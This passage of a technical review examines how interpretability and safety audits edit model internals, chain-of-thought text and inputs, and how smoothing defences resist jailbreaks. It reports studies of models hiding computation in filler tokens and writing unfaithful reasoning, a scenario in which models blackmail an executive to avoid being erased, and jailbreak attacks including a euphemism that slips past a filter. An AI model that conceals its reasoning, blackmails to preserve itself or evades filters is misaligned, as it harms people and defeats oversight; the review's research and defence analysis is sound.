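The library flags any activation with $D > 2$. It labels a flagged activation "harmless" if the patch changes the score by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and "pernicious" otherwise. The run's reliability score is the share of parts without a "pernicious" label, and the library warns the user if this share is below 0.7. In a model with 64 parts, up to 19 could be labeled "pernicious" without triggering the warning.

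The threshold of 2 looks unsuitable for activations with many dimensions. In one dimension, about 5% of normally distributed values are more than two standard deviations from the mean. But $D$ adds up deviations in every direction, so its typical value is about the square root of the number of dimensions. Both reward models in the paper have activations with 4,096 dimensions, so an ordinary activation would have a distance of about 64. Unless the software rescales the distance, it would flag almost every activation.

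The check can also miss unnatural activations, because it assumes normal ones form a single cloud that is densest in the middle. For months on a circle, every real month has a distance of about 1.41. The centre, which represents no month, has a distance of zero, so it looks more normal than any real month. The mixture at $r\sqrt{2}$ has a distance of exactly 2, so it doesn't trigger the flag either.

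A more basic limitation is that the check examines each part separately. A resampled activation is usually normal for the part that receives it but strange in combination with the other activations. In the example with the cancelling numbers, an $h_2$ of 3 is normal on its own and causes a problem only because $h_1$ is still 1.

The size of an effect also does not reveal its cause. A large effect may mean that the part is important and that the patch correctly removed its information. A small effect may result from a dormant change or from two errors that cancel. Grant and colleagues suggest a more direct test. It estimates the unnatural component of a patched activation from its nearest natural neighbours, adds that component to many other activations, and checks whether any outputs change. This separates the unnatural component from the rest of the patch, although it can miss effects in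 contexts that nobody tried.

One of Nadaf's results shows why a reliable check would be useful. For one pair of answers, patching the first MLP block of a reward model changed the score by 30.3 points, while the scores of similar pairs differed by 6.4 points on average. Information about which answer is better can hardly explain a change that large. The library copies activations position by position, so a part's response to one word can end up at a different word in the other answer. This mismatch may account for much of the effect, but a large $D$ wouldn't prove that it does.

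Nadaf calls the check "a partial mitigation, not a solution", and the paper's experiments don't test whether the check's labels are correct. Testing this requires cases where researchers already know which patches are misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* creates such cases by adding hidden pathways to a real model. These pathways have no effect on the ordinary test prompts, so any effect they have after a patch comes from the intervention.

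## What happens when steps of a model's written reasoning are replaced?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is useful to safety auditors because it may reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it. But a model could settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that has no effect on that answer. To test for this, auditors remove or alter a step and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step may not have affected it.

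### Four ways to edit the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four kinds of edit on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Truncation. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away.
- Mistakes. A version of the model without chat training rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the chat model continued from there.
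- Paraphrase. A model that could not see the question reworded the start of the reasoning, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.
- Filler. Rows of dots replaced the whole reasoning, in case the model only needed the extra computation that more tokens allow.

The scores for truncation and mistakes run from 0, if the edits never changed the answer, to 1, if they always did. These are four of the eight results:

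| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three easiest sets. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and replacing it with dots never improved accuracy. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often rely less on their written reasoning.

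Adding mistakes scored higher than truncation on all eight sets, as expected, because a mistake adds false information while truncation only removes information. But the chat model also wrote new reasoning after each mistake, with some randomness in its choice of words. Some answers might therefore have changed even without the edit, and the score counts those changes too.

### Ignored, repaired or redone

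After a step is replaced, the model has to continue from text it might never have written. It may ignore an inserted mistake or correct it a few sentences later, which makes the original step look unimportant. It may also change its answer because the edited text is strange, and the step then looks more important than it was.

*LIFT* (2025) uses truncation as an independent check because truncation leaves no unnatural step in the text to disturb what follows. But truncation still forces the model to answer when it would normally have kept reasoning.

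Models rarely report edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that their reasoning might have been altered, then asked whether it had been. Accuracy was mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing, often even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. When told there was an edit, the models located an irrelevant inserted sentence between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased one. These results make it less likely that models notice the edits in such tests and adjust their answers. However, they may still react to edits without reporting them, and the researchers couldn't test closed frontier models.

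The filler test, which replaces written reasoning with text such as dots, has lost the most reliability over time. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, with no written reasoning. The researchers also copied the model's internal states at the filler positions from one problem to another. The answer to the first problem rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's predictions for the second, so the copied states carried information about the first problem. If an auditor replaces reasoning with a long row of dots and the answer stays the same, the model may have worked out the answer again while processing the dots.

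Replacing reasoning can also make it look more faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole reasoning with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Such a short filler leaves little room for hidden work, but if the filler itself changes the answer, that change also counts as evidence of faithfulness. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Qwen model multiplied four-digit numbers with 90.6% accuracy without written reasoning. Adding Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while adding the names of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero. The paper attributes this to some fillers pushing the model into a different mode of behaviour.

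### Letting the model rewrite the step

Instead of editing a step by hand, an auditor can have the model write it again. This is resampling applied to text rather than to activations. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence $S$ as follows:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the point just before $S$, and let the model continue from there 100 times. Each run begins with a new sentence $T$ in place of $S$.
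2. Discard the runs in which $T$ means roughly the same as $S$, as judged by a model that compares sentences.
3. Let the model continue 100 times from the text that includes $S$.
4. Compare the answers $A'$ from the runs without $S$ with the answers $A$ from the runs with it.

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The model never has to continue from text that someone else wrote. Comparing two sets of runs also accounts for the randomness that affected the test with mistakes, since both sets contain it.

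Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to 20 pieces of reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote for ten maths problems. The model solved these problems between 25% and 75% of the time. For comparison, they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. Calculations seemed to matter most when answers were forced, but under resampling the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

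In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. In the 13th sentence it wrote a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence doesn't show this effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

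*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) used a third method, masking stretches of reasoning and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. The results similarly favored calculations, which were overrepresented by a factor of 11 among the stretches whose masking lowered the probability most.

These results needn't conflict. When a calculation is masked, the model can't look up its result, and the rest of the text stays fixed. When it is resampled, the model usually does the calculation again. Masking therefore measures whether the model uses the written number, while resampling measures whether the sentence changed the course of the reasoning. Masking may also disturb the model, but the two methods would disagree even if it didn't.

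### Doubts about blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten edits with resampled ones. In its main scenario, an AI model that manages a company's email learns that an executive will erase it and that he is having an affair. The researchers collected reasoning that led four open models to blackmail him, then inserted sentences that might discourage the blackmail, such as doubts, ethical concerns or a suggestion to pause.

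Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model's reasoning in another run. These three kinds changed the blackmail rate very little on average. For a fourth kind, called resampled sentences, the model wrote many possible next sentences at the chosen point, and the researchers picked ones with the intended meaning. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

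Macar and colleagues also checked what happened in the 128 characters after each insertion, and repeated this on maths problems:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
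| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. But the plan changed almost equally often with all four kinds of sentence, so being ignored can't fully explain why the final results differed so much. The new plan also wasn't necessarily better. After the handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model's reasoning shifted from the executive's passcode to how to exploit his affair.

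In maths the pattern reversed, and the models ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context.

They attribute the weak effect of handwritten edits on blackmail to unfamiliar text, which the model then corrects or ignores. But the resampled sentences may also have been more relevant. The resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular plan, so it is a sharper objection than the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this." Two of their own results also suggest that relevance matters. Sentences from the same model's other runs had little effect despite their familiar style, as did sentences that an AI agent chose with access to the model's token probabilities. A fair test would compare handwritten and resampled objections that are equally specific.

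### Thirty million tokens for one answer

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The reasoning that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 runs per sentence, each about half as long as the original on average, fully analyzing one answer takes roughly 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues call the amount of compute their main limitation and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

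It also works poorly for steps that a model almost never leaves out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, point out that the estimate becomes very noisy when hardly any runs contain a different sentence. Their own measure, called advantage, avoids this by keeping all the runs:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is that chance after it adds the step $a$ to $s$.

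Suppose a model writes a certain step 95% of the time, and reaches its answer 90% of the time with the step but only 10% of the time without it. Then $V = 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$, and the step's advantage is $0.90 - 0.86 = 0.04$. The advantage is small, even though the step makes a difference of 80 points, because the model almost always writes the step. Comparing against only the runs that omit the step would reveal the difference, but only about five runs in 100 omit it. Du and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since they want to know which steps changed the model's chance of reaching its answer, not which ones the logic requires. An auditor who wants to know whether a step can safely be removed needs to know whether the logic requires it.

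With 50 runs per step, Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of the steps written by a small Qwen model changed its chance of reaching its answer by more than ten percentage points. Random variation alone can easily produce a gap that large between two sets of 50 runs, so they pooled neighbouring steps and looked for lasting jumps. The important steps were hard to recognise from the text. One sentence in which the model wondered about an error had no effect, while a similar one raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. To limit computation, they mostly tested models with long reasoning mode switched off, and where it was on, they left out the longest 19% of responses.

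A removed idea can also come back later in different words. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until it stops reappearing, and measure importance using only runs in which nothing similar comes back. By this measure, sentences that plan the blackmail matter most. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" hardly matter, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. They disappear after one to four rounds of resampling.

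The result for planning partly reflects how the runs were selected. A run that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end with a threat, whatever caused the model to drop the idea. The result for survival is harder to explain by selection, because the blackmail rate barely changed even in runs chosen for lacking statements about survival. Macar and colleagues still don't take this as proof that self-preservation plays no role, since a motive might influence a model without appearing in the text.

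### Same response, different prompt

Influences that the reasoning never mentions need a different test, because there is no sentence to resample. Macar and colleagues studied 40 exam questions on which a hint made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took reasoning that never mentioned the hint and added it, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. The model became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently biased many small choices in the reasoning.

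*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole response fixed and changes only the prompt. At each token of the response, it compares the model's next-token predictions under the two prompts. Since the response is identical, any difference comes from the prompt.

Two models judged whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong, with and without a suggestion from the user. The suggestion that the writer was at fault lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found that Gemma acknowledged the suggestion four times and DeepSeek 113 times.

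Part of the influence passed through tokens that look empty. Im and colleagues replaced the model's activations at the closing question and at line breaks, indents or punctuation with activations from the other prompt. This closed 16.2% of the gap between the two sets of predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times more than replacing activations at the same number of random positions. A full stop or a line break can therefore carry information about the prompt, which is another reason to doubt that a row of dots is a neutral filler.

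Holding the response fixed avoids running the model many times, but it brings back a mild form of the original problem, because the model might rarely write the same response without the suggestion. Im and colleagues use responses from both prompts, and adding one sentence to a prompt is a much smaller change than replacing reasoning with dots, so the mismatch is probably small. The method also misses part of the effect. If the suggestion would have led the model to write a different third sentence, and that sentence would have changed everything after it, a fixed response can show only the first shift in probability. Im and colleagues have tested only this change to the prompt, and leave changes to the reasoning steps for later work.

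## Does filling the gaps with plausible text help?

When a model rewrites a step of its own reasoning, the new text stays close to what it would normally produce. Researchers use a similar approach on the inputs of classifiers and safety filters. A second model, the infiller, fills the gap with plausible content based on the rest of the input. This should avoid the unnatural inputs that mask tokens and grey patches create, but the replacement can also restore the information that the experimenter wanted to remove.

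### Averaging over what could have been there

Researchers used infilling on images before text. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) estimated how a classifier would respond if it had not seen part of a photograph. They had a generative model fill in that part based on the surrounding pixels. Their method looks for the smallest part of a photograph that keeps the classifier confident when the generative model fills in everything else.

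Chang and colleagues compared six fillers on 50,000 photographs. On one measure, a lower score is better and means that the classifier still recognises the object from a small highlighted area. The strongest infiller scored −0.02, while average colour, blur and random colours scored between 0.73 and 0.84. But the same infiller came last, with an error rate of 57.0%, when the explanations were used to draw a box around the object. The researchers consider the box test unsuitable because a compact explanation needn't cover a large object. They also acknowledge that their explanations can only be as good as the infiller.

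Kim and colleagues brought the idea to text as input marginalization. To find out how a classifier would respond without word $i$, they average its output over every word that could stand there:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i \in V} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the class, $x_{-i}$ is the text without the word, and $V$ is the vocabulary. BERT supplies the weights $p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$ by predicting the hidden word. The attribution compares the odds of the class before and after:

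$$\text{score}_i = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_{-i})}{1 - p(y \mid x_{-i})}$$

In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890. The odds fall almost sixfold, so the comma gets a score of 2.5. When infilling puts "a" in the same place, the probability is 0.977. With "not" it is 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the average.

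BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so computing the full average takes many runs of the classifier. Ignoring candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000 leaves an average of 791 per word and barely changes the scores. Explaining a 20-word sentence still takes about 16,000 runs.

Infilling with BERT gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for zeros. This makes the explanations look more sensible, but a classifier might actually rely on neutral words. Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring words and measured the classifier's remaining confidence, where lower is better. Infilling scored 0.497, the unknown-word token 0.517 and zeros 0.528. BERT also generated the replacements in this test, which may favour infilling because it already uses BERT. Hase and colleagues later found that the same kind of averaging lowered accuracy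 more than a mask token did.

### A predictable word gets little credit

Suppose the infiller gives the original word a probability of $p$. Let $f$ be the classifier's output with that word and $g$ its average output over the other candidates. The drop in output is then

$$f - \big[p f + (1-p)\, g\big] = (1-p)(f-g)$$

In the invented example of the safety filter, the infiller assigned "poison" a probability of 0.50. The filter's score was 0.90 with that word and averaged 0.60 with other words in its place, so the drop was 0.15. If the infiller had assigned "poison" a probability of 0.99, the drop would have been only 0.003, even though the same filter could depend just as heavily on the word.

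The infiller can change the scores a lot. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and explained the same classifier again, the score for "film" in their examples fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard the new scores as more accurate because neither word should affect whether a review is positive. But an infiller trained on film reviews is also more likely to predict these words, which lowers their scores regardless of how the classifier uses them. Replacing "film" with another noun and checking the classifier's output would help distinguish these two possibilities.

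Training an infiller specifically for explanations carries another risk. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, train one network to select parts of an image and another to rebuild the whole image from them. The original classifier then labels the rebuilt image, so it doesn't have to process an image with gaps. But the training also rewards rebuilt images that receive the same label as the original. The two networks could therefore learn to encode the label in the choice of parts, much as masks revealed the label in the retraining tests. The method also penalizes differences from the original image and fills the gaps with random values from other images, which should make such a code harder to learn.

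### An editor that tries to change the answer

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use infilling to grade attribution methods. They trained editor models to fill the masked parts of a text so that it fits a given label. For each review, they mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and use the editor to fill them in to fit the opposite label. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. The fewer tokens they have to mask to change the prediction, the more faithful they consider the method.

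The editors kept the text much closer to the instruction-tuned Gemma model's distribution than mask tokens or deletion did. But 6.4% to 10.9% of the largest editor's reviews were off-distribution, compared with 1.3% to 2.6% for the two smaller editors, so a larger editor isn't necessarily better.

With these more natural inputs, most attribution methods did little better than chance on the instruction-tuned model. With the smallest editor, the best method had to mask an average of 40.8% of a short film review to change its label, compared with 44.8% for random choice. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice. The averages count a text whose label never changed as 50%, which makes the gaps look smaller. On the version of Gemma fine-tuned for film reviews, the best method had to mask 33.4%, compared with 44.6% for random choice.

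The editor also tests something different from Kim and colleagues' average. It is given a target label, so it shows whether new words in those places can change the model's answer, whereas the average estimates what the model would output without the original words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor might exploit the classifier's shortcuts. If the classifier labels any review containing "awful" as negative, the editor can change a positive label to negative by putting that word in almost any gap.

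### Two inputs that always agree

People disagree most about infilling when inputs carry the same information. Suppose a model receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1 with equal chance and are always equal in the data. The model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. How much credit should each input get when both are 1?

Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, answer such questions by adding the inputs one at a time. Each input gets the change in output when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. If $v$ is the expected output when only some inputs are known, the credit for $x_1$ is

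$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(x_1) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(x_1, x_2) - v(x_2)\big]$$

The result depends on how the experimenter fills in the unknown input. Conditional filling draws a value that fits the known input, as an infiller does, while independent filling draws a value without using the known input.

| | Conditional filling | Independent filling |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
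| Output with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only $x_2$ known | 1 | 0.50 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Credit for $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0 |

The methods differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Conditional filling then sets $x_1$ to 1 as well, so $x_2$ gets credit for information that the model never reads from it. Input marginalization does even worse here. It removes one input at a time, and the remaining input determines the removed one's value, so both score zero.

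Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for independent filling. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. To learn what a cause does, an experimenter sets it by hand and leaves the other causes alone, which breaks whatever link they had in the data. In the notation of causal inference,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})\big]$$

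Here $T$ is the set of known inputs, and the average on the right draws the unknown inputs $X_{\bar{T}}$ from their usual distribution, whatever the values of the known ones. This doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other in the real world, because it concerns only what happens inside the program. The original theory behind SHAP used conditional filling, while its software used independent filling as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that attempts to improve it were a mistake.

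They tested both kinds of filling on linear models, where they define the correct credit for an input as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Independent filling came much closer to this value. But infilling is supposed to solve the problem of models behaving differently on unfamiliar inputs, and a linear model doesn't have this problem because it follows the same formula everywhere. The test therefore confirms that independent filling gives the credit they want when the problem is absent.

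### Staying on the data

Independent filling requires running the model on the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. A model that returns $x_1$ still gives a sensible output, but a neural network trained on this data could return anything.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how someone could exploit this. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its prediction when only the recorded sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the credit that explanations with independent filling gave to sex fell to zero. Conditional filling gave similar explanations for both networks.

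Whether zero is wrong depends on what the auditor wants to know. The new network may ignore the sex field and infer the same information from other fields. Janzing and colleagues' approach correctly describes that, but it would mislead an auditor looking for discrimination, because people get almost the same treatment as before.

Frye and colleagues also built a case with a known answer. Each normal example has 20 features that roughly agree, all near 0 or all near 1. In an outlier, the first five disagree with the rest. A detector learned to separate the two perfectly, so an explanation should give those five the highest scores. With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so when the data had little noise, and two thirds failed when it had the most. The filling had mixed features from different examples, which created new outliers. Conditional filling led to far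 fewer errors, but the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data, which is not available to any text infiller.

Two methods can learn the conditional average for more complicated data. One trains a generative model to fill the gaps. The other trains a second network to predict the original model's output directly from partial inputs. On handwritten digits, the squared error in estimating the full output was 0.045 for independent filling, 0.026 for the generative model and 0.012 for the second network. The second network also needed about a tenth as many model runs. But a new one has to be trained for each model being explained, while the same generative model can be used for many.

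Conditional filling has a further property that Frye and colleagues count as a strength. For a perfectly accurate model, it gives

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the data, not on the model. A test on data from a drug-use survey confirmed this, as the scores for one model matched those obtained by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 combinations of ten features. So the explanation, like remove-and-retrain, shows which features predict the answer, but not necessarily which ones this model uses.

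*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) supports both approaches, for different purposes. Applicants trying to change a model's decision did better with independent filling, while conditional filling found more of the true features in a biological dataset when the model used few features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option that uses knowledge of how the features affect each other. In the earlier example, each feature gets 0.25 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, but only $x_1$ gets credit if $x_1$ causes $x_2$. It is hard to see how to specify such causal relations between the words of a prompt.

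Whether to use conditional filling to explain a safety filter depends largely on who writes the prompts. Suppose the filter responds only to "poison", which always appears with "without anyone noticing" in its training data. Conditional filling attributes the filter's decision to both phrases, but an attacker who replaces "poison" with a euphemism will still get through because the filter ignores the other phrase. Attackers look for combinations that the training data lacks, so an auditor who wants to predict their success has to test such combinations. The filter's response to them may be an accident of training, but it still determines whether an attack works. Conditional filling is more useful for finding out what a filter responds to in ordinary traffic.

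### Infilling as a defence

Smoothing defences, which take a vote over a model's answers to masked copies of an input, have the same problem with gaps. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) points out that the vote works only if the model can handle masked text, and most models were never trained on randomly masked text. Its solution is to have the model fill the gaps in each copy before answering. This requires no retraining and no access to the model's weights.

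*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) tested this on film reviews and news articles that attackers had altered to make a model mislabel them. Against one attack, the method's accuracy was higher than the next best defence's by 13.2% on the reviews and 19.7% on the news. It lowered accuracy on unaltered news by only 1.2%. It also helped against jailbreaks, as did the two other smoothing methods in the comparison.

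A few altered words in a review are easy to mask and replace, but Pratap and colleagues warned that an infiller tends to rebuild a fluent jailbreak. Restoring a harmful request can help, because the model can then refuse it. In the invented example, an ordinary filler in place of "poison" got the prompt about the neighbour's dog past the filter. If every copy masks that word, an infiller would write "poison" or "catch" 80% of the time, and the filter would block both. A majority vote over 11 copies would then block the prompt 99% of the time. But this defence depends on the infiller's word probabilities. With the animal lover's weights, which favour "feed", each copy has only a 40% chance of being blocked, and the majority vote blocks the prompt 25% of the time.

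Semantic smoothing rewrites each copy of the prompt as a whole, for example by summarizing or translating it. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, a small network learns which kind of rewrite to use for each prompt. The paper reports that this method balanced safety and usefulness better than the other defences it tested, across three models and three attacks. The rewrites also turn GCG's gibberish strings into readable text, which the paper offers as an explanation of how the strings work. But an infiller will produce readable text from almost any gibberish, so the translation need not match how the attacked model interpreted the string. In the later audit on newer models, semantic smoothing slightly raised the average attack success rate.

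### Scramble first, then rewrite

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, which Lin, Niu and colleagues published in May 2026, combines scrambling with rewriting. Their method, DR-Smoothing, works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, normally ten, and scramble random characters or words in each.
2. Rewrite each copy with one of seven operations, such as correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or translating.
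3. Have the model answer every copy, and let a judge decide whether each answer is a refusal.
4. If more than half of the answers comply, answer the original prompt. Otherwise return one of the refusals.

The "uniform" version picks the rewriting operation at random, while the "policy" version uses a small network trained to pick operations that block attacks but still allow useful answers to harmless prompts.

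Lin and colleagues argue that scrambled text is off-distribution and makes a model unpredictable, and that rewriting returns it to a familiar form. They measured attack success with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several strategies in ordinary language. They measured usefulness by accuracy on 541 instructions with checkable requirements, such as writing only in lower case. These are the results for Vicuna, in percent:

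| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | 80 | 38.1 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 96 | 80 | 37.7 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 6 | 37 | 19.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 52 | 19.8 |
| Semantic smoothing, uniform | 7.4 | 42 | 56 | 25.2 |
| Semantic smoothing, policy | 2.2 | 22 | 44 | 35.4 |
| DR-Smoothing, uniform | 3.4 | 36 | 51 | 30.5 |
| DR-Smoothing, policy | 0 | 20 | 38 | 36.7 |

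The pattern was similar on the other models. Qwen2.5 followed 61.6% of the instructions without a defence, 31.3% with SmoothLLM and 58.0% with the policy version of DR-Smoothing. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 63.2%, 44.0% and 61.2%. When PAIR could adapt to the defence, it succeeded against Vicuna 60% of the time with SmoothLLM, 28% with the policy version of semantic smoothing and 22% with the policy version of DR-Smoothing. Erase-and-check held PAIR to 12%, but it reduced usefulness much more than the other defences did.

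DR-Smoothing clearly beats SmoothLLM in these tests. Its lead over the policy version of semantic smoothing, which doesn't scramble anything, is much smaller. On Vicuna, that lead is 1.3 points for instructions and 2 points for PAIR. All the PAIR rates are even numbers, which suggests 50 test prompts, so the 2-point lead may come from a single prompt.

### Why did Vicuna follow more instructions?

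The increase from 19.8% with SmoothLLM to 36.7% with DR-Smoothing may not come from restoring familiar text. SmoothLLM returns an answer to a scrambled copy, while DR-Smoothing, according to its own formula, answers the original prompt once the vote accepts it. SmoothLLM might recover much of its loss by adding that final step, without any rewriting.

If the experiments followed this formula, accuracy could fall mainly because the vote refused harmless instructions. The policy version would have refused about 4% of the instructions that Vicuna normally follows, and the uniform version about 20%, which seems a lot for requests such as writing a letter in lower case. The experiments may instead have scored answers to the rewritten copies. The paper's example shows such an answer: Vicuna didn't follow the lower-case rule when some words of the instruction were scrambled, but did after a rewrite.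 Scoring those answers would give evidence that rewriting helps, but the formula doesn't return them to the user.

### Why did the attacks fail?

Lin and colleagues also tested DR-Smoothing against GCG without the rewriting step:

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 49.4% | 19.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Scrambling without rewriting | 7.2% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
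| Scrambling and rewriting | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Rewriting blocked more attacks, most visibly on Qwen2.5, but it also removes or replaces the attack string, which alone could explain the result. Semantic smoothing's policy version lowered GCG's success on Qwen2.5 to 2.4% without scrambling, so there was no damaged text to restore. The results include no instruction-following score, so we can't tell from them whether rewriting makes the defence more useful.

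In the paper's two harmful examples, Vicuna had refused the scrambled prompt even before the rewrite. One of the rewrites turned GCG's gibberish into fluent extra instructions to "update databases and manipulate settings", which made the text more familiar and also removed the string that the attack depended on.

The paper's theory also suggests that rewriting helps through removal, by moving the prompt further from the original. In the theory, changes from rewriting add to those from scrambling, so the total sooner reaches the number needed to break the attack. A plot of the model's internal representations doesn't fit this well, since prompts in successful defences moved less than those in failed ones. The plot doesn't identify familiarity as the cause either, because successes and failures ended up in the same region.

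The guarantee in the title doesn't resolve this. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability $\alpha$, the paper proves that a vote over $N$ copies refuses with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ when

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

With ten copies and a target of 95%, this requires $\alpha$ to be about 0.89. An exact calculation gives about 0.70, so the bound is safe but not tight, although the paper calls it tight. The next step has a more serious gap, because it assumes that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the amount of scrambling. Phi-4's results in the audit give reason to doubt this, since scrambling may have weakened its refusals. The theorem describes what a vote does once most copies lead to refusals, but doesn't establish that they will.

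The paper also recommends a faster version with two copies, which takes 1.6 seconds per prompt instead of 7.7 with ten and kept GCG's success rate to at most 1% on Llama 2. With two copies, "more than half" means both, so a single refusal blocks the prompt. This helps against attacks but could also block more harmless requests. The paper gives no instruction-following score for this version.

Harmful requests with no attack text would test the paper's claim better. Researchers could look for requests that a model refuses as written but answers once scrambled, then rewrite the scrambled copies and check that the rewrites keep the original meaning. If the refusals return, familiar wording is the likely reason, because these requests contain no attack for the rewrite to remove.

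## Can a model be trained or corrected to handle gaps?

An infiller fills the gap before the model processes the input. The alternative is to leave the gap in place and change the model so that a black patch or mask token no longer pushes its predictions towards a particular answer. Researchers have done this by training models on masked inputs, redesigning networks to skip missing parts, and correcting the outputs of trained models.

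### How far do the predictions lean?

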